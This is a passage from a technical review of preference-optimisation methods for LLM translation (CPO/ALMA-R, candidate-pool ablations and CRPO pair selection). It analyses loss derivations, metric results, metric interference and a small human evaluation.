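On each metric, the model trained on that metric's rankings scores highest, but the advantage is small. In translation out of English, ranking with KIWI-XXL instead of XCOMET added 0.44 points on KIWI-XXL, compared with a total gain of about three points. Developers could thus have ranked the translations with only one of the two 10-billion-parameter metrics. But the experiment cannot detect an error that the two metrics share, because ranking with either one would have put the error into the training data, and translations containing it would then have scored well in the test.

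In another experiment, Xu and colleagues removed one model's translations from the pool, leaving the other model's and the reference. For translation into English, quality fell most when they removed GPT-4's translations, and for translation out of English, it fell most when they removed ALMA's.

The average scores on the FLORES test may explain this. GPT-4's translations scored highest into English, so removing them took away the best candidates for the chosen translation. ALMA's scored lowest out of English, so they must often have been the rejected translation. Without them, training no longer paired the model's own mistakes with something better. Xu and colleagues conclude only that both sources help.

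### Why near-misses make better rejected translations

The last data experiment replaced the rejected translations with artificial ones. Xu and colleagues made these by copying each chosen translation, then deleting words with a probability of 15% and swapping neighbouring words with a probability of 30%. In an example from their conference slides, "I like eating apples" becomes "like apples eating". FLORES sentences average 21 words, so a typical copy would lose about three.

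| Rejected translations | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA before CPO) | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| Damaged copies | 82.18 | 88.23 | 83.13 | 92.80 |
| Lowest-scoring real translations | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

In translation out of English, the damaged copies raised KIWI-XXL by about half a point, compared with three points for real translations, and barely raised XCOMET. Into English, they produced more than 60% of the gain from real translations on both metrics. Some of that gain must come from the chosen translations, which were the same in both versions and are also trained on directly by CPO.

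The loss function helps explain the difference. CPO scales each pair's gradient by σ(−margin), and calculates the margin from the model's current log-probabilities. Suppose the chosen translation has a log-probability of −14. If the rejected translation is fluent but omits one detail, it might also have −14, which gives a margin of 0 and a factor of 0.5. If the rejected translation is a scrambled sentence, it might have −54. With β = 0.1, the margin is then 4 and the factor is 0.018, so the pair's gradient is weighted about 28 times less. ALMA hardly ever produces scrambled sentences, so training it to avoid them changes little.

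The content of the pairs also matters. A damaged copy differs from the chosen translation through random grammatical errors and missing words. A real translation that scored lower may use the wrong sense of a word or leave out a clause, mistakes that a strong model still makes, or it may differ only in style. Some of the advantage of real translations could therefore come from the model learning which style KIWI-XXL and XCOMET score highly, and this experiment cannot separate that effect from better translation.

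Closer pairs are not always better, as Yang's trouble with consecutive pairs showed. A close pair is useful only if the metric ranks its two translations correctly. Unlike Vajda and colleagues, Xu and colleagues describe no minimum score difference, so a pair could enter the ALMA-R data even when all three candidates had almost the same score.

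## ALMA-R: the contrastive loss and its results

Xu and colleagues could have trained ALMA on their pairs with DPO, but they object to its cost. Keeping a reference model doubles the memory that training needs, and running two models on every translation doubles the processing time. A developer can avoid some of this by recording the reference model's log-probabilities once before training, since they never change. CPO drops the reference model altogether and adds an SFT term on the chosen translation. (A different method with the same name, described in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025), trains language models on the best of several continuations of a text.)

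### Removing the reference model

The DPO margin is the difference between two quantities. The first, m, comes from the model under training, and the second, m_ref, is the same expression for the reference model:

$$m = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad m_{\mathrm{ref}} = \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

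The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$-\log \sigma(m - m_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,m_{\mathrm{ref}} - m}\right)$$

Xu and colleagues replace the reference model with a uniform one, U, which gives every translation the same probability. Its two log-probabilities cancel, so m_ref is zero and only the model under training remains:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta; U) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma(m)\right]$$

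This step on its own is a common option in DPO software. For example, the DPO code from the chip maker Cerebras has a "reference-free" switch that sets the reference model's part of the margin to zero.

The cancellation works only if U is uniform over whole translations. A model that picked every token uniformly at random would give shorter translations higher probabilities, so m_ref would not be zero for a pair of different lengths. Trained models also tend to give longer translations lower probabilities, because each extra token adds a negative log-probability to the sum. DPO removes most of this length effect by subtracting m_ref, which contains much the same effect as m, but in CPO it stays in the margin.

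Some related losses correct for length by dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens. *InSPO* (2025) recommends doing this for both texts in a pair so that training does not favour shorter ones. SimPO, another loss without a reference model, also uses the average per token and requires the chosen text to score higher than the rejected one by a set amount. Hugging Face's widely used implementation of CPO lets developers combine it with SimPO, according to its documentation, *CPO Trainer*.

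### The upper bound and its assumption

To justify the uniform model, Xu and colleagues prove a theorem about DPO with an unusual reference model, π_w, an ideal model that always produces the chosen translation. The theorem states that, for some constant C,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta; \pi_w) + C \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta; U)$$

The proof is short. The ideal model gives the chosen translation a probability of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so only the rejected translation contributes to m_ref. With a = π_w(y_l | x)^β, the DPO loss for one pair is log(1 + e^(−m)/a). Adding the constant log a turns this into log(a + e^(−m)). Since a comes from a probability, it is at most 1, and therefore

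$$\log\left(a + e^{-m}\right) \;\le\; \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the loss with the uniform model. Reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, and it can be computed without knowing π_w.

The assumption causes a difficulty, however. If the chosen translation has a probability of exactly 1, every other translation, including the rejected one, has a probability of 0, so a is 0 and the constant log a is infinite. The left-hand side of the last inequality is still defined but reduces to −m. A loss of −m gives every pair equal weight, however well the model already ranks it. This is the unweighted version of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate.

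The uniform loss is therefore better behaved than the loss it is meant to approximate, and the gap between them grows as training succeeds. As m rises from 0 to 3, the uniform loss falls from 0.693 to 0.049, while the other falls from 0 to −3.

The theorem also does not show that CPO approximates ordinary DPO, which starts from an SFT checkpoint and uses it as the reference model. A similar bound holds for any fixed reference model, good or bad, because for each pair

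$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,m_{\mathrm{ref}} - m}\right) \;\le\; \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right) + \max(m_{\mathrm{ref}}, 0)$$

and the last term doesn't change during training. A bound that every reference model satisfies reveals little about whether the two losses produce similar translators.

The losses differ in which pairs they emphasise. Suppose β = 0.1 and the model initially gives the chosen translation a log-probability 20 higher than the rejected one in one pair, so m is 2, and 20 lower in another, so m is −2. DPO starts with a margin of zero for both pairs and weights them equally, at 0.5. CPO weights the first at 0.12 and the second at 0.88. CPO therefore concentrates from the start on pairs that the model has in the wrong order, whereas DPO trains the model to improve on every pair.

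### Adding the SFT term

Like the DPO loss, the loss so far lets both log-probabilities fall together. Xu and colleagues therefore add a constraint that the model must stay close to the ideal model on the chosen translations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_w(y_w \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)\right] < \epsilon$$

They turn the constraint into a penalty with a weight of 1. Because π_w gives the chosen translation a probability of 1, the divergence becomes 1 · log 1 − 1 · log π_θ(y_w | x), which is just the SFT loss. The full CPO loss is

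$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(m)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

Developers can change the weight, since the derivation does not require it to be 1. Hugging Face uses 1 as the default.

For one pair, the gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\big(1 + \beta\,\sigma(-m)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;+\; \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

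Training moves against the gradient, so the first part raises the chosen translation's log-probability and the second part lowers the rejected one's. As the model learns to rank the pair correctly, σ(−m) shrinks and the contrastive loss contributes less to the update, while the 1 from the SFT term stays constant.

### The balance between the two terms

In this formula, the SFT term is a sum over all tokens of the chosen translation. SFT software usually averages over tokens instead, which makes the term many times smaller. Hugging Face's documentation describes the term only as a mean over the chosen responses, which could mean averaging over tokens or over whole translations.

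In the Cologne example, the balance between the pushes on the two candidates depends heavily on whether the SFT term is a sum or an average over tokens. Candidate A, the correct translation, starts at a log-probability of −14, and the nonsensical candidate D starts at −11. With β = 0.1, m is −0.3 and σ(0.3) is 0.574, so the contrastive term pushes each translation with a strength of 0.057. If the SFT term is a sum, the total push on A is 1.057, about 18 times the push on D. If the SFT term is an average and A has 12 tokens, the total push on A is 0.141, about two and a half times the push on D.

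The next table applies both versions to the two outcomes from the earlier DPO example. In outcome 1 the correct translation became more probable, and in outcome 2 both translations became less probable.

| | log-probability of A | log-probability of D | Contrastive term | CPO loss, SFT term summed | CPO loss, SFT term averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −14 | −11 | 0.854 | 14.85 | 2.02 |
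| Outcome 1 | −12 | −15 | 0.554 | 12.55 | 1.55 |
| Outcome 2 | −16 | −19 | 0.554 | 16.55 | 1.89 |

The DPO loss is the same for both outcomes, while both versions of the CPO loss are lower for outcome 1. With a summed SFT term, outcome 2 has a higher CPO loss than the starting model. Averaging the term gives weaker protection, because outcome 2 still lowers the loss.

### Results on the WMT test sets

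Xu and colleagues trained ALMA-13B-LoRA with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), updating only 12 million added parameters. They made one pass over about 22,000 pairs in batches of 128, or roughly 170 updates, with β = 0.1. They trained a single model on all ten translation directions.

For comparison, the team also trained ALMA by SFT on the chosen translations alone and by standard DPO on the pairs. The Icelandic test data came from WMT's 2021 competition and the rest from its 2022 competition. The table gives averages over the five directions out of English and the five into English.

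| | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, out of English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| CPO (ALMA-R) | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
| WMT winners | 84.81 | 93.78 | 81.19 | 87.13 |
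| Reference translations | 83.47 | 92.85 | 80.10 | 85.77 |

Only CPO improved translation out of English. Into English, SFT alone gave about half of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL and 70% of it on XCOMET. Much of the benefit in that direction therefore came from training on better translations and did not require rejected ones. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter ALMA showed the same pattern. Its KIWI-XXL score out of English rose from 80.80 to 83.34 with CPO but fell slightly with SFT and with DPO.

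The 3.3-point gap between SFT and CPO in translation out of English also suggests that the SFT term was an average. If it had been a sum, CPO's updates would have been nearly the same as SFT's, and a gap that large would be surprising.

ALMA-R scored higher than GPT-4 when translating out of English, even though GPT-4 had supplied many of its training examples. The chosen translations scored at least as well as GPT-4's own on the average of these two metrics, which helps explain the result.

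The team also tested ALMA-R on WMT's 2023 data for German, Chinese and Russian, to and from English. It averaged 78.97 on KIWI-XXL, compared with 76.00 for ALMA, 77.72 for the competition winners and 77.18 for TowerInstruct, another translation model built on LLaMA-2. On XCOMET, ALMA-R scored 89.74 and the winners 88.24. However, the winning Chinese–English system beat ALMA-R by about a point on KIWI-XXL. For the two Russian directions, which had no human ranking, the winner is the system with the highest COMET-22 score.

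### Which part of the loss helps

CPO differs from DPO in two ways, and Xu and colleagues separated them by adding the SFT term to ordinary DPO.

| | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, out of English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO with SFT term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

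The SFT term accounts for nearly all of the difference between DPO and CPO in translation into English. In translation out of English, it accounts for 2.7 of the 3.7 points on KIWI-XXL, and removing the reference model adds the remaining point. Removing the reference model therefore mainly saves memory and time, though it may also somewhat improve the quality of translation out of English.

The SFT term does not work by itself either. For translation out of English, SFT alone and DPO alone each lowered the KIWI-XXL score, but combining them raised it by two points. Xu and colleagues also trained a model with only the contrastive half of CPO, and it did worse than the model trained with the full loss.

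A plausible reason is that plain DPO reduced the probability of the chosen translations along with that of the rejected ones, an effect called likelihood displacement (outcome 2 above). To limit it, *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) recommends training on pairs whose two answers are sufficiently distinct. The two translations in an ALMA-R pair often differ only slightly, and the SFT term may be what makes it safe to train on them. Xu and colleagues don't report how the probabilities changed under DPO, so this is a guess.

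The comparison also doesn't show that DPO needs an SFT term for every translation model. Yang and colleagues improved BLOOMZ-mt with plain DPO, using the model's own samples and β = 0.7. The ALMA experiment used β = 0.1 and a single pass, and plain DPO might have done better with other settings.

### Did the translations improve, or only the scores?

Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to rank the training pairs and to evaluate ALMA-R. This is a case of metric interference, and ALMA-R could have learned to score higher on the two metrics without translating any better. They recognise this possibility and offer several pieces of evidence against it.

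They first point out that models trained on one metric's rankings improved almost as much on the other metric. They also tested these models on KIWI-22, the smaller CometKiwi from 2022, which was not used in the ranking. For translation out of English, the KIWI-22 score rose from 82.48 to 83.31 after training on KIWI-XXL's rankings and to 83.09 after training on XCOMET's. The models are therefore unlikely to have learned only the quirks of one network. But KIWI-22 also belongs to the COMET family and may share its biases.

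BLEURT is a better check because it is not part of the COMET family. ALMA-R raised the average BLEURT score from 75.02 to 76.04 out of English and from 73.96 to 74.79 into English, with gains in all ten directions. These gains are very unlikely to come from a weakness specific to COMET models, but they could come from a bias in human ratings, since both COMET and BLEURT were trained on such ratings.

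Scores on different metrics are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues reprint estimates of how often people would agree with a metric about which of two systems is better, given the difference in their scores. For example, a difference of 1.24 points on KIWI-XXL corresponds to 80% agreement, and a difference of 0.06 points corresponds to 50%, which is chance. The next table applies these estimates to the change from ALMA to ALMA-R.

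| | Change, out of English | Estimated agreement | Change, into English | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIWI-XXL | +3.08 | 90–95% | +0.93 | 70–75% |
| XCOMET | +1.29 | 80–85% | +2.37 | 90–95% |
| KIWI-22 | +0.86 | 90–95% | +0.80 | 85–90% |
| COMET-22 | +0.74 | 85–90% | +0.62 | 80–85% |
| BLEU | −4.84 | over 85% that ALMA is better | −0.37 | 50–55% that ALMA is better |

The first two rows are probably too optimistic, because the estimates don't account for training on a metric's own rankings. COMET-22 scores, which use reference translations and were not used to rank the pairs, still point to a real improvement in both directions. They don't support every claim made for ALMA-R, however, because the WMT winners still scored higher, with 88.40 against 87.74 out of English and 85.60 against 85.21 into English. Xu and colleagues attribute such disagreements between metrics to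 flawed reference translations.

BLEU scores conflict with the other metrics for translation out of English. Xu and colleagues argue that BLEU has become outdated for strong models, because a good translation can be worded in many ways. They cite a WMT winner that scored 64 BLEU on Czech–English, nearly 20 points above any of their own models, although QE metrics rated it below ALMA-R. They suspect that its developers trained it on text very similar to the test set.

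That argument is persuasive, and the rise in COMET-22 makes a breakdown like BLOOMZ's repetition unlikely. But the argument does not explain why BLEU fell so much. SFT on the same chosen translations, most of them by machines, lowered BLEU by only one point. Most of the drop therefore came from adding the contrastive term, which moved the model further from human translators' wording. None of these metrics can show whether readers would prefer the new wording.

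The weakest part of Xu and colleagues' case is their argument from the failure of the other methods. They reason that SFT and DPO used the same metric-ranked data and did not raise the metrics, so raising a metric without translating better must be difficult, and CPO's gains must be real. But SFT did raise both metrics for translation into English, and DPO raised them in both directions once it had an SFT term. Where the scores fell, the drops were small. For translation out of English, people would agree with the resulting ranking only 55 to 70% of the time. Such small changes mean that the two methods learned little from the pairs, and a method that learns more from them will also pick up more of whatever the metrics wrongly reward. Yan and colleagues had already shown that large gains on a metric are possible without better translation, with a model that produced praise for a hotel in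 response to unrelated sentences.

### The human evaluation

The most direct evidence comes from a human evaluation. Xu and colleagues drew 400 sentences from the 1,875 in the Chinese–English test set and recruited four speakers of both languages. Each speaker rated ALMA's and ALMA-R's translations of 100 sentences, with the two translations in random order. They used a scale of 0 to 6, where 4 meant that the translation largely kept the meaning with only minor problems and 6 meant that it was perfect.

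Human raters gave ALMA an average score of 4.86 and ALMA-R 5.16. The published percentages correspond to 150 sentences where ALMA-R scored higher, 89 where ALMA did, and 161 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 10,000 times. The same person rated both translations of each sentence, so the difference can't be explained by some raters being stricter than others.

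The study therefore shows that ALMA-R translates Chinese into English better than ALMA does, which no automatic metric could establish. It doesn't show that the contrastive loss caused the improvement, because the raters saw no translations by the SFT model. On this language pair, SFT alone had produced 59% of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL and 44% on XCOMET. The raters didn't see GPT-4's translations either, so the claim that ALMA-R matches GPT-4 depends entirely on metrics.

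Chinese–English was also a favourable choice. ALMA-R gained 2.8 points on KIWI-XXL in that direction and less than one point in each of the other four directions into English. The BLEURT gain for Chinese–English was the largest of all ten directions. The study did not cover translation out of English, where KIWI-XXL rose by three points and BLEU fell by nearly five.

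## Which translations to pair: two studies on ALMA

After CPO training, ALMA's translations out of English scored higher on neural metrics and lower on BLEU. In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the candidate pool was the cause. They repeated the training on ALMA-13B-LoRA with the same FLORES-200 sentences and the same three candidates for each, then changed which candidates could be paired. In *CRPO*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled all candidates from ALMA-7B and used the model's own probabilities to help select the pairs.

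### Neural and lexical metrics disagree

None of the study's six authors had helped develop ALMA or CPO, so the first experiment is also an outside check on ALMA-R. Three of the six, Ricardo Rei, Pierre Colombo and Nuno Guerreiro, had helped develop XCOMET.

The team ranked the candidates with one metric at a time, whereas Xu and colleagues had averaged two. The table shows results for translation out of English on the WMT 2022 test data, with candidates ranked by XCOMET without a reference translation. MetricX is a neural metric from Google that predicts errors, so lower scores are better. The version used here also takes the human reference translation as input.

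| | XCOMET | KIWI-XXL | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA before training | 91.91 | 81.17 | 1.83 | 49.49 | 28.28 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 92.38 | 81.67 | 1.77 | 50.28 | 28.91 |
| CPO | 92.75 | 83.60 | 1.64 | 47.69 | 25.63 |

CPO gave the best score on all three neural metrics and the worst on both lexical ones. SFT on the same chosen translations improved all five scores slightly. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, SFT slightly lowered the neural scores for translation out of English. The SFT results may differ because of the ranking or the decoding method, since Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

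A bias shared by the COMET metrics cannot easily explain the gain, because MetricX belongs to another family and improved in all five directions out of English. MetricX does share one weakness with them, since it was also trained on human ratings. For translation into English, the metrics did not conflict, as CPO raised both XCOMET (from 87.80 to 89.95) and chrF (from 58.53 to 59.83).

### Removing one candidate from the pool

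The team removed each candidate in turn and retrained with CPO to find out which ones caused the fall in chrF. These are the results for translation from English.

| Candidate pool | XCOMET | KIWI-XXL | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 92.75 | 83.60 | 1.64 | 47.69 |
| Without ALMA's translations | 92.74 | 83.13 | 1.65 | 48.54 |
| Without GPT-4's translations | 92.22 | 83.16 | 1.67 | 46.82 |
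| Without reference translations | 92.44 | 81.97 | 1.78 | 50.67 |

Including the human reference translations lowered the lexical scores. Without them, chrF ended up more than a point above its value before training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that some candidates can harm preference tuning. But leaving out the references also removed two thirds of the gain on KIWI-XXL and about three quarters of the gain on MetricX, the two neural metrics that were not used to rank the pairs.

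Based on a rough estimate from the paper's average chrF scores, almost nine in ten pairs contrasted a human translation with a machine translation, more than one might expect from a pool of three. A reference translation scores 100 against itself, while the translations by ALMA and GPT-4 averaged about 60. The chosen translations averaged 76 and the rejected ones 78, so people must have written around 40% of the chosen translations and nearly half of the rejected ones. The two machine translations probably resembled each other, which often left the human one at the top or bottom of the ranking.

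Ranking with chrF gave a more extreme result. chrF always ranks the reference translation first if it is in the pool. For translation out of English, CPO on these pairs lowered chrF itself from 49.49 to 42.50, and XCOMET from 91.91 to 88.89. When the team removed the reference translations and let chrF rank the other two, chrF rose above its original score to 51.11, but XCOMET still fell to 90.83 and KIWI-XXL to 79.37. The two kinds of metric therefore conflicted even without human translations in the pairs.

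### Always choosing the same translator

In another test, the team built three datasets. The chosen translation was always ALMA's in the first, the human translation in the second and GPT-4's in the third. The rejected translation had to have a lower XCOMET score than the chosen one, and the team discarded sentences for which no such candidate existed. The table again covers translation out of English.

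| Chosen translation | Training | XCOMET | KIWI-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA's | SFT | 91.94 | 81.21 | 49.35 |
| ALMA's | CPO | 91.75 | 81.06 | 48.56 |
| Human | SFT | 92.35 | 81.94 | 50.12 |
| Human | CPO | 86.97 | 80.01 | 39.81 |
| GPT-4's | SFT | 91.96 | 80.83 | 50.73 |
| GPT-4's | CPO | 90.50 | 78.81 | 50.22 |

When the human translation was the chosen one in every pair, CPO lowered XCOMET by five points and chrF by almost ten. SFT on the same human translations raised both scores, so the translations were good enough to learn from, and the damage came from contrasting them with the rejected ones.

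A likely explanation is that the model learned to tell the two translations in each pair apart by origin. A human translator may choose freer wording, reorder clauses or split a sentence differently from a machine. If the human version is always the chosen one, the model can use these differences to reduce the loss by moving away from machine-like wording in general, without learning which translation is more accurate. This need not bring its output closer to what a particular translator wrote, which would explain why chrF fell.

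CPO's weighting probably makes this worse. Suppose ALMA gives its own translation a log-probability of −15 and the human one −40. With β = 0.1, the margin is −2.5 and the pair gets a weight of 0.92, where the maximum is 1. The contrastive term then strongly pushes down the probability of text that ALMA normally writes, including the correct parts.

The results with GPT-4 fit this explanation. Its translations had the highest average XCOMET score in the pool, yet always using them as the preferred translations lowered scores on both neural metrics out of English under CPO. In the ordinary pool, human translations are sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, so origin is a much less reliable cue. Origin may still have been partly useful out of English, where human translations scored higher on average than ALMA's and so were probably preferred more often.

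The breakdown was not uniform, however. With human translations always chosen, XCOMET fell by about 12 points for Czech and 13 for Icelandic, but rose slightly for German and Russian, even though chrF fell by more than eight points in both. For translation out of English on the 2023 test data, MetricX improved from 2.42 to 2.33 while XCOMET fell from 86.19 to 81.01. Because the neural metrics conflict this much, only human readers could establish how bad the translations were. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation among the study's limitations. It also leaves unclear whether the smaller fall in chrF after ordinary CPO reflects worse translations or just different wording.

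### Pairs from ALMA alone

If differences in origin cause the trouble, taking both translations from one model should reduce it. The team sampled 50 translations of each source sentence from ALMA, ranked them by XCOMET score, and found where ALMA's greedy translation would fall in the ranking. They used the translation a fixed number of places above that point as the chosen one and the translation a fixed number of places below it as the rejected one. For example, if the greedy translation would fall at place 30, with place 50 the best, steps of 12 up and 20 down would pair the translations at places 42 and 10. The chosen translation therefore scored at least as high on XCOMET as the greedy translation, and the rejected one scored no higher.

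To make the comparison fair, the team matched the first such dataset to the average XCOMET scores of the three-candidate data, about 97 for the chosen translations and 88 for the rejected ones. They later adjusted the step sizes to get the best result.

| CPO training data, out of English | XCOMET | KIWI-XXL | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates | 92.75 | 83.60 | 1.64 | 47.69 |
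| ALMA only, matched scores | 92.69 | 82.91 | 1.69 | 49.02 |
| ALMA only, adjusted steps | 92.87 | 83.47 | 1.66 | 49.11 |

The adjusted version nearly matched the three-candidate pool on neural metrics, and its chrF fell by 0.4 points from the original 49.49, compared with 1.8 points for the pool. This is better evidence than the removal experiment because the adjusted version kept the gains on KIWI-XXL and MetricX. It also shows that most of the lexical loss was avoidable. The three-candidate pool still scored slightly higher on XCOMET for translation into English, at 89.95 against 89.58.

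The adjusted steps came from comparing nine datasets, which combined three quality levels for the chosen translation with three for the rejected one.

| Quality level | Average XCOMET, chosen | Average XCOMET, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 93.60 | 75.36 |
| Middle | 95.77 | 84.54 |
| High | 98.16 | 92.15 |

ALMA's greedy translations averaged 93.09. The best results came from pairing chosen translations at the high level, about 105% of that score, with rejected ones at the middle level, about 90%. Lowering the rejected translations to 75 or raising them to 92 made the trained model worse. Yang and colleagues' trouble with neighbouring pairs and Xu and colleagues' weak results with damaged copies are consistent with these results.

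The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern, because the team used XCOMET both to rank the pairs and to score the results, and compared the nine datasets on the same WMT 2022 test data used in the table above. On the 2023 data, the adjusted steps still raised the XCOMET score for translation out of English from 87.94 to 88.50, but made almost no difference for translation into English.

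Sampling from one model does not always work this well. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Machine Translation with Self-Supervised Preference Data*, tried it as a baseline with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on Chinese–English, pairing the samples with the highest and lowest XCOMET scores. XCOMET rose only from 90.28 to 90.43, and KIWI-XXL fell slightly. They argue that a model's own samples often differ too little in quality. Alternatively, the highest- and lowest-scoring samples may be a poor choice of pair, as the nine datasets suggest. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues got their best XCOMET and MetricX scores by mixing pairs built from the model's own corrections with pairs built from GPT-4o's, so translations from another model can still be useful.

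### Adding the model's confidence

Confidence-reward driven preference optimisation (CRPO), from Cui and colleagues, is a rule for selecting pairs, not a new loss. A model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly, and metric scores alone do not show which pairs those are. CRPO therefore favours pairs in which the rejected translation has a much lower metric score than the preferred one but a higher probability under the model.

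The first version of the rule estimates how far training would move the model on a pair. The difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen translation y_w and the rejected translation y_l should grow by

$$\Delta = \big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y_l \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

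where π_ref is the model before training and π_after the model afterwards. Since π_after is unknown at this stage, the rule needs an assumption about it. Inserting the exact solution from the DPO derivation makes the model's probabilities cancel and leaves only the difference in metric scores, divided by β. Cui and colleagues instead assume that training would make each translation's probability proportional to e^(K·R), where R is its metric score and K is a constant. This gives the score they call CR+:

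$$\mathrm{CR}{+} = K\,\big[R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big] + \big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The team set the constant to 50 to bring the two parts to a similar scale. The assumption is more convenient than realistic, because DPO keeps the trained model close to the reference model. CR+ is best understood as a heuristic that should be judged by its results.

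The second version starts from the CPO loss before training, which is high when the model prefers the rejected translation. Weighting that preference by the difference in metric scores gives a product that needs no constant:

$$\mathrm{CR}{\times} = \big[R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big] \cdot \big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

In both versions, the candidate with the highest metric score becomes the chosen translation. The rejected translation is the one with the highest CR score among the candidates to which the model assigns a higher probability than the chosen one. If no candidate has a higher probability, the sentence is left out.

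The four translations of the Cologne sentence illustrate the rule. Candidate A, the correct one, has a metric score of 0.93 and becomes the chosen translation. Suppose the model gives it a log-probability of −14. This model hardly ever produces the nonsensical D, unlike the weaker model in the earlier examples.

| Possible rejected translation | Metric score | Log-probability | CR+ | CR× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
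| B (leaves out the strike) | 0.81 | −9 | 6.0 + 5 = 11.0 | 0.12 × 5 = 0.60 |
| C ("delayed" for "cancelled") | 0.74 | −10 | 9.5 + 4 = 13.5 | 0.19 × 4 = 0.76 |
| D (word-for-word nonsense) | 0.58 | −30 | 17.5 − 16 = 1.5 | 0.35 × (−16) = −5.60 |

A rule based on the highest and lowest metric scores would pair A with D, which the model already avoids. CRPO pairs A with C, which contains a serious mistake that the model is likely to make. B ranks second, partly because it omits something, and shorter translations are usually more probable.

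### Results of CRPO

The team sampled 64 translations of each of about 24,000 source sentences from ALMA-7B and scored them with the average of XCOMET-XL and KIWI-XL, two metrics of 3.5 billion parameters each. They trained with DPO plus an SFT term, at β = 0.1, and compared CRPO with other ways of using metric scores:

- QE fine-tuning is SFT on the candidate with the highest score.
- RSO draws eight candidates at random, accepting high-scoring ones more often, and builds pairs from them.
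- RS-DPO keeps pairs whose scores differ by more than a threshold.
- MBR best-worst is Yang and colleagues' method, with BLEURT as the metric.
- The triplet data are the ALMA-R pairs.

The table gives averages over all ten directions, multiplied by 100. The first three metrics played no part in CRPO's selection.

| | COMET-22 | KIWI-22 | BLEURT | XCOMET-XL | KIWI-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-7B | 85.59 | 81.40 | – | 92.03 | 73.06 |
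| QE fine-tuning | 85.63 | 81.49 | – | 92.43 | 73.38 |
| RS-DPO, higher threshold | 85.53 | 81.40 | 74.04 | 92.05 | 73.11 |
| Triplet data | 85.81 | 81.68 | 74.44 | 92.74 | 73.71 |
| MBR best-worst | 85.89 | 81.74 | 74.63 | 92.40 | 73.57 |
| RSO | 85.98 | 81.97 | 74.51 | 92.77 | 74.03 |
| CRPO with CR× | 86.12 | 82.17 | 74.90 | 93.07 | 74.51 |
| CRPO with CR+ | 86.18 | 82.18 | 74.97 | 93.11 | 74.62 |

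CRPO led on every metric, including BLEURT, the metric used to rank the MBR pairs, so it is unlikely that the model only learned the quirks of the two selection metrics. The comparison with RS-DPO is less informative because RS-DPO may have failed for lack of data. At its lower threshold, it kept about three pairs per sentence for English–Chinese but found pairs for only a fifth of the English–German sentences.

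The team showed the contribution of confidence most clearly by dropping it and pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one. COMET-22 reached 85.94, so the metric scores alone produced about 60% of CRPO's gain. Dropping the metric difference from CR+ and selecting by confidence gave a similar result, 85.92, though the metric still determined which translation in each pair was better. A third variant paired the model's most and least probable candidates, regardless of which scored higher. It reached only 85.08, below the untrained model, so pairing translations that differ greatly in probability evidently does not help in itself.

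With NLLB-1.3B, an older type of translation model, the advantage nearly disappeared. COMET-22 rose from 83.62 to 84.69 with CR+, 84.66 with RSO and 84.65 with the triplet data. Cui and colleagues report that CRPO's lead over RSO is statistically significant, but a difference of 0.03 points is too small to matter in practice.

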